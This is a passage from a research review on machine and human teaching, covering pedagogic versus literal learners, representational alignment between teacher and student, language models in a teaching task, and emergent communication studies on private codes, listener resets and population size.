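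They also tried a model where each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. A half-and-half mixture described the teaching group best overall, and the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time when all the simulated teachers used it. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when each simulated teacher used the mixture that best described a real individual. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than an even mixture within each person did.

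Milli and Dragan acknowledge that variation explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner would have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and the literal learner handles these better too.

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner a better model of people did not improve its guesses. They used the mixture model, which predicts people's moves far better than either pure model. They point out that good predictions of what a teacher will do don't guarantee good inferences about what the teacher means.

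They prove this with a small example. A teacher gives three lessons on concept A and six on concept B, and uses the same ambiguous example in a third of the lessons on each. One model of the teacher has these rates right. Another wrongly assumes that the teacher uses the ambiguous example in two thirds of the lessons on B. Both models start by assuming that A and B are equally common.

After the ambiguous example, the accurate model gives B a probability of 1/2, and the inaccurate one gives it 2/3. Two of the three ambiguous lessons were about B, so the inaccurate model gives the better inference. Its error offsets the learner's other error, which is not knowing that B is twice as common. A learner who knew this and had the accurate model would also get 2/3. But learners rarely have every part of their model right, so improving one part can make the whole model worse.

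### How literal are people as learners?

Research on language also finds large differences between people. In a reference game, a speaker uses a word or symbol to pick out one of several objects, and the listener has to work out which one. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) found that a model in which people reason to different depths predicted players' behaviour better than one in which everybody reasons alike, especially for listeners. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) cites work by Heyman and Schaeken on the inferences people draw from what a speaker leaves unsaid. Some people consistently drew these inferences, others consistently took the words literally, and a third group was inconsistent.

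*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) found that, in one-shot online games, a model of a literal listener who also considers which objects are likely targets described listeners' behavior at least as well as a model of a listener who reasons about the speaker's choice. Speakers, however, did tend to choose informative words. If this holds for teaching, people would often form the second-best pairing in the theorem, a pedagogic teacher with a literal learner. This pairing is somewhat less efficient than the best one, but safer when the teacher turns out not to be teaching.

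It probably doesn't hold for all teaching, however. In Shafto and colleagues' experiment with lines, people did read the cards pedagogically, but the researchers had told them that a teacher chose the cards. This removed much of the uncertainty that makes such a reading risky.

### A teacher that uses itself as a model of the student

A teacher that knows little about a student can still ask what it would conclude if it were the student. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes simulated robots that do this. Suppose a green and a red block lie close together, with a blue block further away, and the teacher wants to show that blue and green should be close. Moving the blue block to the green one also brings it near the red one, so the goal is ambiguous. Moving the green block to the blue one makes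 the goal clear, because only those two blocks end up close together.

The teacher in their experiments trained alone, before it had a student. After each successful attempt at one of 35 block arrangements, it used Bayes' rule and its own habits to infer which goal its movement suggested. It received an extra reward if the inferred goal matched the one it had been pursuing. This gradually favoured movements that could not be mistaken for attempts at another goal. Some students received a similar reward for recognising their own goals from their own movements.

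Pairs in which both partners had this extra training learned faster and with less confusion about goals than pairs without it, especially when the teacher gave few demonstrations. The teacher finished training first, so it couldn't develop a private code with its student. But the two robots had the same body, possible goals and method of inference, so the teacher was a good stand-in for the student. The experiment measured only how well the robots learned, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the demonstrations clearer.

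### Teachers who misjudge what learners consider

Unlike their students, human teachers often already know the answer. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested how well people allow for this difference. They told 20 adults that a machine lit up whenever two of five blocks, B and E, were both on top of it, regardless of the other three. The adults then chose examples to teach someone who had never seen the machine. They gave 8.2 examples on average, although three would have been enough, and rated their confidence that these would work at 6.05 out of 7.

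Ten learners studied each teacher's examples, for a total of 200 learners. Only 52% could explain the rule afterwards. Another 21% understood that some combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one. About 22% had a different kind of rule in mind, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell an English word.

To find out whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a model learner that considered only certain rules. With 30 simple rules, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E", the model assigned the right rule a probability above 95% after seeing the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. With 120 rules, including ones such as "B, together with E or C", it did so for only five teachers. The teachers' examples were good for a student with few hypotheses, but a student with many would have needed more of them.

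With the 30 rules, the model's literal learner, which treated the examples as random, succeeded for 13 teachers, while its pedagogic learner, which assumed a teacher had chosen the examples, succeeded for 15. In this task, which rules the student would consider mattered far more than whether the student reasoned about the teacher.

A second experiment confirmed this with people. Another 200 learners saw the same examples after first learning how two similar machines worked, both of which also responded to particular blocks. 75% explained the rule correctly, and seven people gave the wrong kind of explanation, down from 45.

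These results count against a simple version of the idea that human teaching is readable because teachers know little about their partners. The teachers chose sensible examples, and a person who knew the rule would easily have seen why they fitted. But half of the learners still missed what the examples were meant to show, because their teachers did not know enough about them. Knowing little about a learner may discourage teachers from using private codes, but it also makes their teaching less effective.

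### Choosing which connection to reveal

A teacher can sometimes work out what a student knows by watching the student act. Harootonian and colleagues developed a task that tests whether people do this. The student moves down through a network of circles, collecting the points in each circle visited. The student knows only some of the connections between circles and takes the best route those connections allow. The teacher sees all the connections and the student's route, and can reveal one connection to the student.

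In one example from the instructions, the student takes a route worth 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. The last step goes to a circle worth one point, although another connection from the same place leads to a circle worth three. The student would have taken that connection if they had known about it, so they must not know it. Revealing it raises the total to six.

A *Bayes-optimal teacher* makes this kind of inference systematically. It considers every set of connections the student might know, weighs each by how well it explains the route, and reveals the connection with the highest expected gain:

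expected gain = the sum, over each possible set of known connections, of (its probability given the route) × (best score with the new connection − best score without it).

A much easier rule of thumb is to reveal the connection whose two circles have the most points combined. The rule ignores the student's route, so it might pick a connection the student has just used.

*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) reports three experiments with this task. Some people taught as if they had worked out what the student knew, which psychologists call mentalizing, and others as if they were following a rule of thumb. Their scores accordingly formed a higher and a lower cluster. An earlier analysis by Harootonian and colleagues found that the most effective teachers reasoned about the student.

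People also changed strategy with the circumstances. Those who practised on networks where the rule of thumb gave good answers relied on it more, and then did worse on networks where it was misleading. A hint could counteract this. Before each practice choice, the researchers asked some people to mark three connections that the student probably didn't know, which improved their teaching even after the hints stopped. People who instead had to mark the connections with the most points relied more on the rule of thumb.

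So people sometimes fail to take the student into account even when they could, because mentalizing takes effort and a rule of thumb is often good enough. This might also partly explain why the pedagogic learner did badly in Milli and Dragan's test, although the two tasks are different and nobody has compared them directly.

### Language models in the same task

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the task to a dozen language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They usually ran each model 30 to 40 times, counting each run as one teacher. Each run covered 40 networks, without feedback. The researchers then compared every run with the same strategies they had used for people.

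Most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, and for most of them that strategy also best described their choices. They tended to do worse on the same networks as people did. For seven models, the correlation with human scores across networks was between about 0.76 and 0.89, though for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick it was not significant. Models differed less from run to run than people did from one another. Exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose runs fitted a mixture of strategies, much as the human group did.

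The hints affected the models differently than they affected people. The models followed them well, marking the connections that the student probably didn't know or those with many points, as asked. But marking the unknown connections did not reliably improve their later teaching, and for several models both kinds of hint made it worse, with the high-value hints doing the most harm. Some models got worse even on the practice networks, where they made their choice right after the hint.

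Models that were already near the best possible score had little room to improve, which may explain some of the missing benefit but doesn't explain the decline. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models treat a hint as one more instruction to carry out, whereas for people it makes the useful reasoning easier.

A close fit to the Bayes-optimal teacher also doesn't prove that a model represents what the student knows. The researchers point out that a model might have learned shortcuts that give the same answers on these networks. The instructions also help by telling the teacher that the student took the best route available, so the models had to infer what the student knew but not how the student reasoned. In Milli and Dragan's test, by contrast, the learner's difficulty was that it did not know how its partner was reasoning.

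The results narrow one gap between human and machine teaching. These models chose helpful information for a student they had never trained with, and they struggled in roughly the same places as people. But the task doesn't allow a private code. Every connection a teacher can reveal is a true fact about the network, and the student adds it to what it knows, so even a teacher trained jointly with its student could not have made a connection mean something else. The experiment therefore can't show whether language models would avoid the giraffe if it were available.

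Most of these models also taught more consistently than people did. A human teacher may be reasoning about the student or saving effort, and the student often can't tell which. A student who assumed deliberate teaching would therefore probably go wrong less often with the models than with people, at least in tasks like this one. It is still unknown whether the models would be as consistent under tighter limits. Harootonian and colleagues propose restricting the time or the amount of text that a model may use before it answers. If models weigh effort as people seem to, they should then switch to simpler rules.

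## When teacher and learner differ in priors and representations

The adults who taught the block machine chose sensible examples, but many of their learners were considering rules that the teachers had not thought of. A teacher and a learner can differ in this way and in two others before a lesson starts:

- They may give different *weights* to the same concepts. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) simulates students who are learning to calculate with fractions. One kind of student uses the procedure for multiplication when it should add, so it might work out 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5. Another uses the procedure for addition when it should multiply. Both kinds consider the same nine possibilities and start with little belief in the right one, but a correctly worked addition is news only to the student who adds wrongly.
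- They may consider different *sets* of concepts. A learner who suspects that the distance between the blocks matters is considering a rule that is missing from the teacher's set. The right concept can also be missing from the learner's set. Cicalese, Filho and Laber, in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, study this case, in which the teacher can aim only for the closest approximation.
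- They may judge *similarity* differently. A child who groups animals by where they live may extend a new word from a dolphin to a shark, while a biologist would sooner extend it to a cow. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two parties judge the same things to be similar.

If a learner gives the right concept too little probability, more examples can correct this, because under Bayes' rule a small probability can grow. But a concept the learner isn't considering has zero probability, and examples can't raise it until the learner thinks of the concept. If the teacher and learner judge similarity differently, the learner may accept every example and still apply the concept to the wrong things.

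### Why people expected lines of in-between length

Milli and colleagues suspected that people learned less than the student network partly because they had a different prior. Many people who saw one line from each of two clusters seemed to think that lengths in between belonged too.

Suppose the two lines are 4 and 16 units long. The test lines were 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units long, so the correct answer is to accept 4 and 16 and reject the rest. The true explanation of the pair is two narrow peaks at 4 and 16, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Another explanation is one broad peak with a mean of 10 and a spread of 6, the bell curve that fits the two lines best. The table shows the probability density each explanation gives to each length.

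| Length of test line | Two narrow peaks | One broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.040 |
| 8 | under 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 12 | under 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 0.040 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.017 |

Someone who believes in the broad peak will find lines of 8 and 12 more typical than the two lines they saw. But the lines they saw are evidence against the broad peak. Their joint density is about 0.040 (0.199 × 0.199) under two peaks and about 0.0016 (0.040 × 0.040) under one. The pair is therefore about 24 times more likely under two peaks, and a learner should still prefer one peak only if they gave two peaks a prior weight below about 4%.

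This simplified illustration favours the two-peak explanation because it assumes that the learner already knows where the peaks would be. A real learner has to find them. If every position from 0 to 20 is equally likely beforehand, for the two peaks and for the single one, the advantage shrinks from 24 to about 1.5, because the learner must find two positions under the two-peak explanation and only one under the other. A learner who gave two peaks a prior probability below about 40% would then prefer a single peak. A mild leaning towards a single peak could therefore produce the in-between answers.

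Alternatively, the participants may never have considered two peaks. Showing a second pair of lines at 4 and 16 would help to separate the two explanations. In the simpler calculation, a learner who initially gives two peaks a 1% probability raises it to 20% after one pair and 86% after two, while a learner who isn't considering two peaks stays at zero. Milli and colleagues showed only one pair per concept. The student network, by contrast, could only guess two peaks, because its output was two numbers giving their positions. It couldn't answer "one broad peak", so the teacher never had to rule that out.

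Some participants may have had a third idea, that the concept was every length from 4 to 16. This range fits the two examples better than the broad peak does, and a helpful teacher would convey it by showing its two ends. If they did, they interpreted the examples sensibly but assumed a different kind of concept.

### Do people expect a single peak?

A 1986 experiment supports the idea that people start out expecting distributions with one peak. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak showed 48 students abstract "paintings" by an invented artist, each with three coloured rectangles of varying size. Half of the students saw sizes that clustered around one value, and the other half saw sizes that followed a U shape, with small and large rectangles common and medium ones rare.

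After 20 paintings, students in the U-shaped group still tended to attribute medium-sized paintings to the artist, although they had seen hardly any. After 150, they favoured neither the middle nor the extremes. Eight other students saw 600 paintings over four days, and their answers matched the U shape. They were already fairly accurate on the first day, after seeing no more examples than the students who saw 150, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that people who signed up for four days may have concentrated harder.

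Their later experiments showed that the expectation can change. People learned a category with several peaks more easily if the previous category had several peaks or a lopsided shape than if it followed a bell curve. Milli and colleagues left open how to ensure that a human student has the right idea of which concepts are possible. One possible way is practice on similar concepts, which also helped learners in the second experiment by Aboody and colleagues.

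Other evidence points the opposite way. Nie, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Illusory bimodality in repeated reconstructions of probability distributions*, had 48 students repeatedly watch 60 new animated meteors land among 20 positions and then draw how likely each position was. When all positions were equally likely, the drawings tended to have two peaks, even from students who had not yet seen a distribution with two peaks. Nie and colleagues also cite work in which people learned a distribution with four peaks from 70 samples, and a study suggesting that people who report a bell curve may have learned only the average.

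So people don't expect a single peak in every task. The students who watched meteors saw far more data than two lines, and they had to draw a whole distribution, which may have encouraged them to look for structure. A preference for one peak is still a plausible explanation of the in-between answers, but the 2017 data can't distinguish it from the other two explanations.

### Teaching with a wrong model of the learner

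In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) worked out how much harm it does when a teacher is wrong about the learner's prior. Their simulated student keeps a score for each hypothesis, starting from its prior. Each example that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η (eta) is the student's learning rate. The teacher looks for the shortest lesson that should bring the student's error down to a target ε.

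Suppose the teacher's estimate of each prior probability is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value. Devidze and colleagues prove that the student's error after the lesson is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

If the teacher aims for an error of 0.1% and every estimate is within 50% of the truth, the student's error is at most 0.3%. Even if the estimates are off by up to 80%, the student's error is at most 0.9%.

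This guarantee holds when the teacher and student give different weights to the same hypotheses, but not when they consider different sets of hypotheses. If the teacher gives no weight to a hypothesis that the student considers, as happened with the teachers of the block machine, δ₁ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite.

Mistakes about the learning rate can be much more harmful. Suppose the teacher thinks that η is 0.9 when it is 0.5. After three examples that contradict a wrong hypothesis, the teacher expects the hypothesis's score to have fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, but it has fallen only to 12.5%, so the teacher stops too early. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any mistake in η, however small, there are problems in which the student ends up with an error of at least one half. A teacher who underestimates the rate can make the lesson far too long.

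The simulations used 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 hypotheses about how to tell them apart. Wrong priors did little harm, but wrong learning rates led to large errors or long lessons. Most of these problems arose because the teacher stopped at the wrong time, which it could avoid by checking the student's actual progress.

Devidze and colleagues also considered a teacher who is slightly wrong about which images resemble each other. The bound on the student's error depends on how many examples a hypothesis could classify differently because of the teacher's mistake. With a learning rate of 0.5, each additional example doubles the bound. Small random mistakes of this kind did little harm with the moth and butterfly images, but this is weak evidence about a teacher and student who organise the images in quite different ways.

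Teachers may not notice when they misjudge what a learner knows. In the simulations of *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), teachers who didn't know a robot's prior, or which features it used, greatly overestimated how well it had learned unless it gave them feedback. Information about the learner also helped human teachers in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), where 101 people taught with and without statements about what the learner understood. The statements brought the learner's final beliefs closer to the target, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations), and the study assumed that teacher and learner used the same features to describe the world.

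### When a teacher's typical example looks odd to the student

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2024, revised 2025). In their task, a teacher and a student each have a grid of the same items, where nearby items count as similar. The teacher knows each item's category and reveals the label of one item per category. The student must then label the rest.

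To reduce alignment, the researchers swapped items on the teacher's grid. The teacher, a simple program, still picked an item near the centre of each category on its own grid, but that item might be in a corner on the student's grid. The label was still true and the choice still followed a sensible rule, but the example could look no better to the student than a random one.

The researchers first simulated students that give each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. These students did better with well-aligned teachers, and sometimes learned more from an aligned teacher who made mistakes than from a misaligned one who made none.

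The team then tested 480 people as students. Some saw a 6-by-6 grid of blank cells, and others saw a 7-by-7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by features such as neck length. The categories were either the grid's four quadrants or its columns. Accuracy generally rose with alignment. Students whose teacher made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as students whose teacher had an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8.

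With four categories, a student who would have scored 90% with a perfect teacher would score about 55% with a teacher whose error rate was 0.4. On this estimate, poor alignment can do as much harm as getting two labels in five wrong. But no participant had a teacher who made mistakes. Sucholutsky and colleagues added the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and scoring people again. A real teacher with that error rate might have confused people further or lost their trust.

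The benefit of alignment was less regular when the categories were columns. Several participants labelled the grid in tile-like patterns instead of going by the nearest example, and the researchers suggest that people have a strong prior against column-shaped categories. A teacher can therefore share a student's view of which items are close together and still be wrong about which categories the student expects. By contrast, the human teachers who strung bead patterns from left to right had an advantage, since they could probably count on their learners to read that way.

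A teacher who knows the student's grid can choose examples to suit it. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers who tested 100 random selections of examples on a model of their class and kept the one that gave the highest average accuracy. This worked well for a single student. In larger classes, one set of examples had to serve students with different grids, so accuracy fell steeply as the class grew, before levelling off.

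They also assigned 1,000 simulated students to teachers according to both alignment and error rate. In one set of simulations, the students averaged 38% accuracy, compared with 37% when every student got the most accurate teacher, 33% with random assignment and 43% with the best possible assignment. In another set, using both alignment and error rate tied with giving everyone the most accurate teacher at 39%, although the best tenth of students did better when the assignment took alignment into account (61% against 57%). So although alignment had a large effect within a pair, matching students to teachers this way produced only a small gain.

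The simulated students never adjust their grids, have only one lesson and can't tell whether a teacher is reliable, while real students can change how they see the material as they learn. The misalignment is also random. People and networks are more likely to differ systematically, for instance by attending to different features, and a teacher might learn to correct for a systematic difference.

Closer alignment doesn't always help. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) reports experiments in which robot-control networks learned to match the internal features of image-recognition networks. The researchers scored each network by how well the similarity between situations in its features reflected the similarity between the movements those situations called for. When four control networks learned to match the same image network, the two with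 lower scores than that network improved and the two with higher scores got worse. These were all machines, and the "teacher" supplied features instead of choosing examples. But the result suggests that matching a partner's representation helps only if it suits the task better than one's own.

### Is mismatch a cause of readable teaching or an obstacle to it?

An invented case shows both effects. A teacher orders four animals by height (dog, horse, elephant, giraffe), while the student orders them by weight (dog, horse, giraffe, elephant). In their private code, the teacher conveys each animal by showing the next one up, and the largest by showing the smallest.

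| Teacher means | Teacher shows | Student concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Horse | Dog |
| Horse | Elephant | Giraffe |
| Elephant | Giraffe | Horse |
| Giraffe | Dog | Elephant |

The student gets one animal in four right, the same as guessing. If the teacher showed the target animal itself, the two orders wouldn't matter. Angluin and Kriķis intended the same effect when they proposed giving teacher and student incompatible hypothesis spaces to prevent coding tricks.

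The mismatch can also lead the student to misinterpret a good example. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "animals at least as big as an elephant" and shows an elephant, the smallest member of the category. The student concludes that only elephants belong, although the teacher meant to include giraffes too.

Joint training can remove the mismatch, which further weakens the case for mismatch as a cause. A student network trained with this teacher would soon learn to order the animals by height. Two randomly initialized networks also interpret examples differently at first, yet they still develop private codes. So a mismatch can block a code only if it persists through training.

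In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the equations of Shafto and colleagues to cases where teacher and learner differ. They proved that slightly different priors, or slightly different associations between examples and concepts, change the best teaching plan only slightly. This helps human teachers, who never match their students exactly. But the proof doesn't require the associations to be natural, so a small mismatch would disrupt a private code just as little.

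If the mismatch is very large, the learner can't learn from the teacher's examples. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that communication in general needs enough common ground for one party to interpret the other's signals. A moderate mismatch might favour readable examples by ruling out codes that depend on details the two parties don't share, but only if they do share the natural meaning of the examples.

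The 2017 experiments show that teaching can be readable without a mismatch between teacher and learner, at least when readability is measured by resemblance to human strategies. The best-response teacher adapted closely to its fixed student's expectations and still chose natural examples. A mismatch appeared only when the same teacher taught people, and it probably lowered their scores.

Teachers may do better if they are aware that a student could differ from them. A teacher who knew that some students order animals by weight could show both an elephant and a giraffe, and students with either order would understand. Using examples instead of explanations may also help. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths found in *Show or Tell?* that demonstrations are more robust than explanations when teacher and learner perceive different things.

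None of these studies trained two permanently different networks together and then tested whether people could follow their examples. Such training might still not produce examples that people understand, because a mismatch rules out only codes that depend on what differs between the networks. If both networks could detect a faint pixel pattern that people overlook, they could still base a private code on it, however much their priors differed.

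## Changing partners, new learners and limited memory

A private code has no drawback for a pair that always works together. Most people, however, teach many students, and each new student starts from the beginning. Students also forget, so they would struggle to remember a long list of arbitrary pairs such as "giraffe means dog". Any of these facts might help to explain why people teach in readable ways. Researchers have simulated each of them with networks, mostly in games where a *speaker* network sees an object and sends a message made of arbitrary symbols, and a *listener* network has to identify the object.

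### Structure, generalisation and readability

Most of these studies measure how orderly a code is or how well it copes with new objects, and a code can do well on both counts without being readable to people. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, print a language that one of their speakers developed for coloured shapes. Part of it looks like this:

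| | Black | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | bc | hc | dc |
| Square | bg | hg | dg |
| Star | bd | hd | dd |

The language has *structure*, meaning that similar objects get similar messages. The usual measure of structure is *topographic similarity*, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly structured language scores 1, and this one scores 0.97. Structure can help with *generalisation*, which means success with new objects. For example, someone who knows "bg", "bc" and "hc" can work out that "hg" is a blue square.

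As with Kottur and colleagues' dialogue agents, however, an outsider could learn the code but not guess in advance that "h" stands for blue.

### Replacing the listener

Li and Bowling tested whether a speaker that is repeatedly paired with new listeners develops a language that is easier to teach. They trained each speaker for 300,000 steps and replaced its listener with a new, randomly initialised network every 6,000 steps, for a total of 50 listeners. In a second version, the speaker kept one listener throughout. They ran each version 1,000 times.

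Pairs identified about 97% of the objects with or without replacement. Average structure rose to 0.59 during training with replacement and fell to 0.51 without replacement. New listeners also learned the languages from runs with replacement faster than those from runs without it. The effect on structure is modest, since even the languages from runs with replacement were far from perfectly structured on average.

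Having more listeners did not strengthen the effect. When the researchers gave a speaker ten listeners and replaced them one at a time, structure stayed at about 0.56. When they replaced all ten at once, it rose to 0.59 again. Li and Bowling suggest that abrupt change matters. Replacing a speaker's only listener cuts the success rate to 20%, the same as guessing, and the speaker starts trying other messages. Replacing one listener in ten cuts it only to about 82%, so the speaker has little reason to change. If the same is true of people, one new student in an established class would have little effect on how a teacher teaches.

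### The two parts of the shared error

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, give a more precise account of what goes wrong when a speaker and listener train together. The best possible listener would know how common each object is and how likely the speaker is to send each message for it, and would interpret messages by Bayes' rule, like the student in the model of Shafto and colleagues. Write ρ\*(x | m) for the probability that this listener gives to the object x after the message m, and ρ(x | m) for the probability that the real listener gives. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right object, its average splits exactly into two parts:

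average error = H(X | M) + the average over messages of D(ρ\*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))

H(X | M), the *information part*, measures how uncertain the best possible listener would still be after hearing the message. It is zero when every message refers to only one object. The rest is the *co-adaptation part*, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D measures how far the real listener's beliefs are from those of the best possible listener, and it is zero when they agree.

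An invented example with four equally common objects (a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle) shows the difference. Errors in the table are in bits.

| Speaker | Listener | Information part | Co-adaptation part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a different message for each object | Is certain of the right object | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a different message for each object | Gives the right object a probability of 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
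| Conveys only the colour | Gives both objects of that colour 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conveys only the colour | Gives all four objects 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A perfect private code has neither kind of error, so neither part favours readable messages. The split is useful because the two parts behave differently on objects the networks did not see in training.

In the main experiment, objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, so there were a million possible objects, but the networks trained on only 4,000 of them. To measure the two parts, Rita and colleagues froze both networks and trained a new "probe" listener on the speaker's messages until it was as good as possible. The probe's remaining error is an estimate of the information part, and the original listener's additional error is an estimate of the co-adaptation part.

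The information part soon fell to almost zero on both training objects and new ones, so the speaker was giving new objects distinct messages. The co-adaptation part kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. It had *overfitted*, because the pair had come to agree on the objects it trained on and that agreement did not carry over to new ones.

The speaker still needs to adapt to a listener. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation part from the speaker's goal, generalisation was about 15 percentage points lower. They therefore kept it but changed the listener:

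1. Update the speaker once.
2. Replace the listener with a new, randomly initialised network.
3. Train this listener on the speaker's current messages, and stop when it no longer improves on a separate set of 1,000 objects. This is called *early stopping*.
4. Use the listener's answers to update the speaker again, and repeat from step 2.

They also tried training each new listener for a fixed number of steps. Listeners learned too little with fewer than 50 steps and overfitted with more than 250. The table compares these methods with ordinary joint training. Generalisation is the share of attributes that a separate listener, also trained with early stopping, got right on new objects.

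| How the listener trained | Generalisation | Structure | Co-adaptation error on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously, alongside the speaker | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuously, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Continuously, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Restarted, with early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Restarted, with the best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

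Weight decay penalises large values of a network's adjustable numbers, which makes memorising harder. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal signals. Making these changes to the listener helped more than making similar changes to the speaker, which suggests that most of the overfitting comes from the listener.

Restarting also helped with photographs, especially when there were few to learn from. With a hundredth of the training data, generalisation rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 on ImageNet. With all the data, it rose by only two or three percentage points. These gains in generalisation did not come with gains in structure, so one measure can improve without the other.

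In the 2017 experiment, Milli and colleagues prevented the student from adapting at all. Rita and colleagues' listener adapts to the speaker thousands of times, but each time it starts afresh and stops before it has memorised the training objects. These results show that a listener can adapt without ruining a code's structure.

The code could still become unreadable to people when listeners are replaced, because the new listeners learn only from the speaker's messages. For example, a teacher might shift every point of a rectangle three units to the right. A new student could learn this code quickly, because one rule covers every rectangle. Restarts would probably remove a code that has to be memorised case by case, but they would do little to remove this one.

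### Generations of learners

In *iterated learning*, each generation learns a language from the output of the one before, as children learn from their parents. Ren and colleagues (2020) applied this to neural networks in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. When they reset both speaker and listener between generations, highly structured languages gradually became dominant, although they make up only a small share of all possible languages. In one such language, the first symbol stood for the colour and the second for the shape.

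Whether this works depends on how the learners perceive the objects. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) describes networks that communicated how many objects of each of two kinds they saw. Structured languages came to dominate when the input listed the two numbers separately or showed the objects as an image. They did not develop when the input was in a third format called a "bag", even though the networks had to convey the same numbers.

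Repeatedly teaching a code to new learners therefore favours whatever those learners find easy. The resulting code should suit people if the learners are people, but if they are networks that perceive the world differently, it could become easier for each new network without becoming any easier for a person.

### Limits on memory and vocabulary

A structured code helps when memory is limited because there are fewer associations to remember. To describe Rita and colleagues' million objects, a code with one symbol for each value of each attribute needs only 60 associations, whereas an arbitrary code needs a million. Kottur and colleagues' dialogue agents developed a structured language when they had few symbols and no memory of the previous round, though the researchers introduced both limits together. Rita and colleagues also cite work by Cornish and colleagues in which limits on people's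 memory for sequences gave rise to language-like structure.

But structure can emerge without such limits. Rita and colleagues' speaker could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allows about 10,000 messages for every object, and neither network had a special restriction on memory. Restarting the listener was enough to raise structure from 0.22 to about 0.4. The researchers emphasise that this structure did not come from limits on memory, network size or the number of possible messages.

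One could object that restarting a listener is itself a memory limit, since the new network keeps nothing the old one learned. Early stopping and weight decay also make it harder to memorise individual messages. On this view, the useful human limitation is that people can't memorise thousands of a partner's quirks, and the need to remember a short lesson matters much less. The 2017 experiments fit this view, because jointly trained pairs still developed private codes even though their lessons often had only two examples, which left students little to remember within each lesson.

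None of these experiments tested whether limited memory makes examples readable to people. A short memory favours a code with few rules, but even a one-rule code, such as "shift every point three units to the right", could be unreadable to someone who doesn't know the rule.

### Why larger populations often don't help

Teaching many students might prevent private codes, because a code that suits one student would confuse the others. Preliminary results from *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019) gave this idea some support, since populations developed more general representations than a single pair did.

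The largest early test gave less encouraging results. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained populations of 1, 10 and 50 speaker–listener pairs, mixing partners at random. The listener had to pick the right photograph out of 1,024. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
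| One pair, best of the ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Chaabouni and colleagues found that larger populations had no consistent advantage over the best single pair. The comparison is fair because training 50 pairs in a population takes about as much compute as training 50 pairs separately and keeping the best. Results improved when speakers sometimes imitated the most successful speaker in a small group and listeners voted on the answer. They also found no significant correlation between structure and generalisation on photographs.

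Other studies disagree about the effect of population size. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) contrasts these results with those of Tieleman and colleagues, who found an advantage for larger populations. According to *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), enlarging a community does not consistently improve its language, but it does help when the agents learn at different speeds.

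*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) explains why population size alone may have so little effect. A listener with several speakers can learn all their codes. If one speaker's word for "dog" is 7 and another's is 12, the listener can learn both, as long as neither speaker uses the other's number for something else, so training doesn't push the speakers towards a shared code. Michel and colleagues prove that once training has settled, a fully connected population of any size maximises the same kind of objective as a single pair.

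Their solution, *partitioning*, combines a speaker and a listener in each agent, just as people both speak and listen. An agent's listener learns only from its own speaker, but the speaker also earns rewards when its neighbours' listeners interpret its messages correctly. Because those listeners have learned only their own speakers' codes, the speakers have to converge on a shared language.

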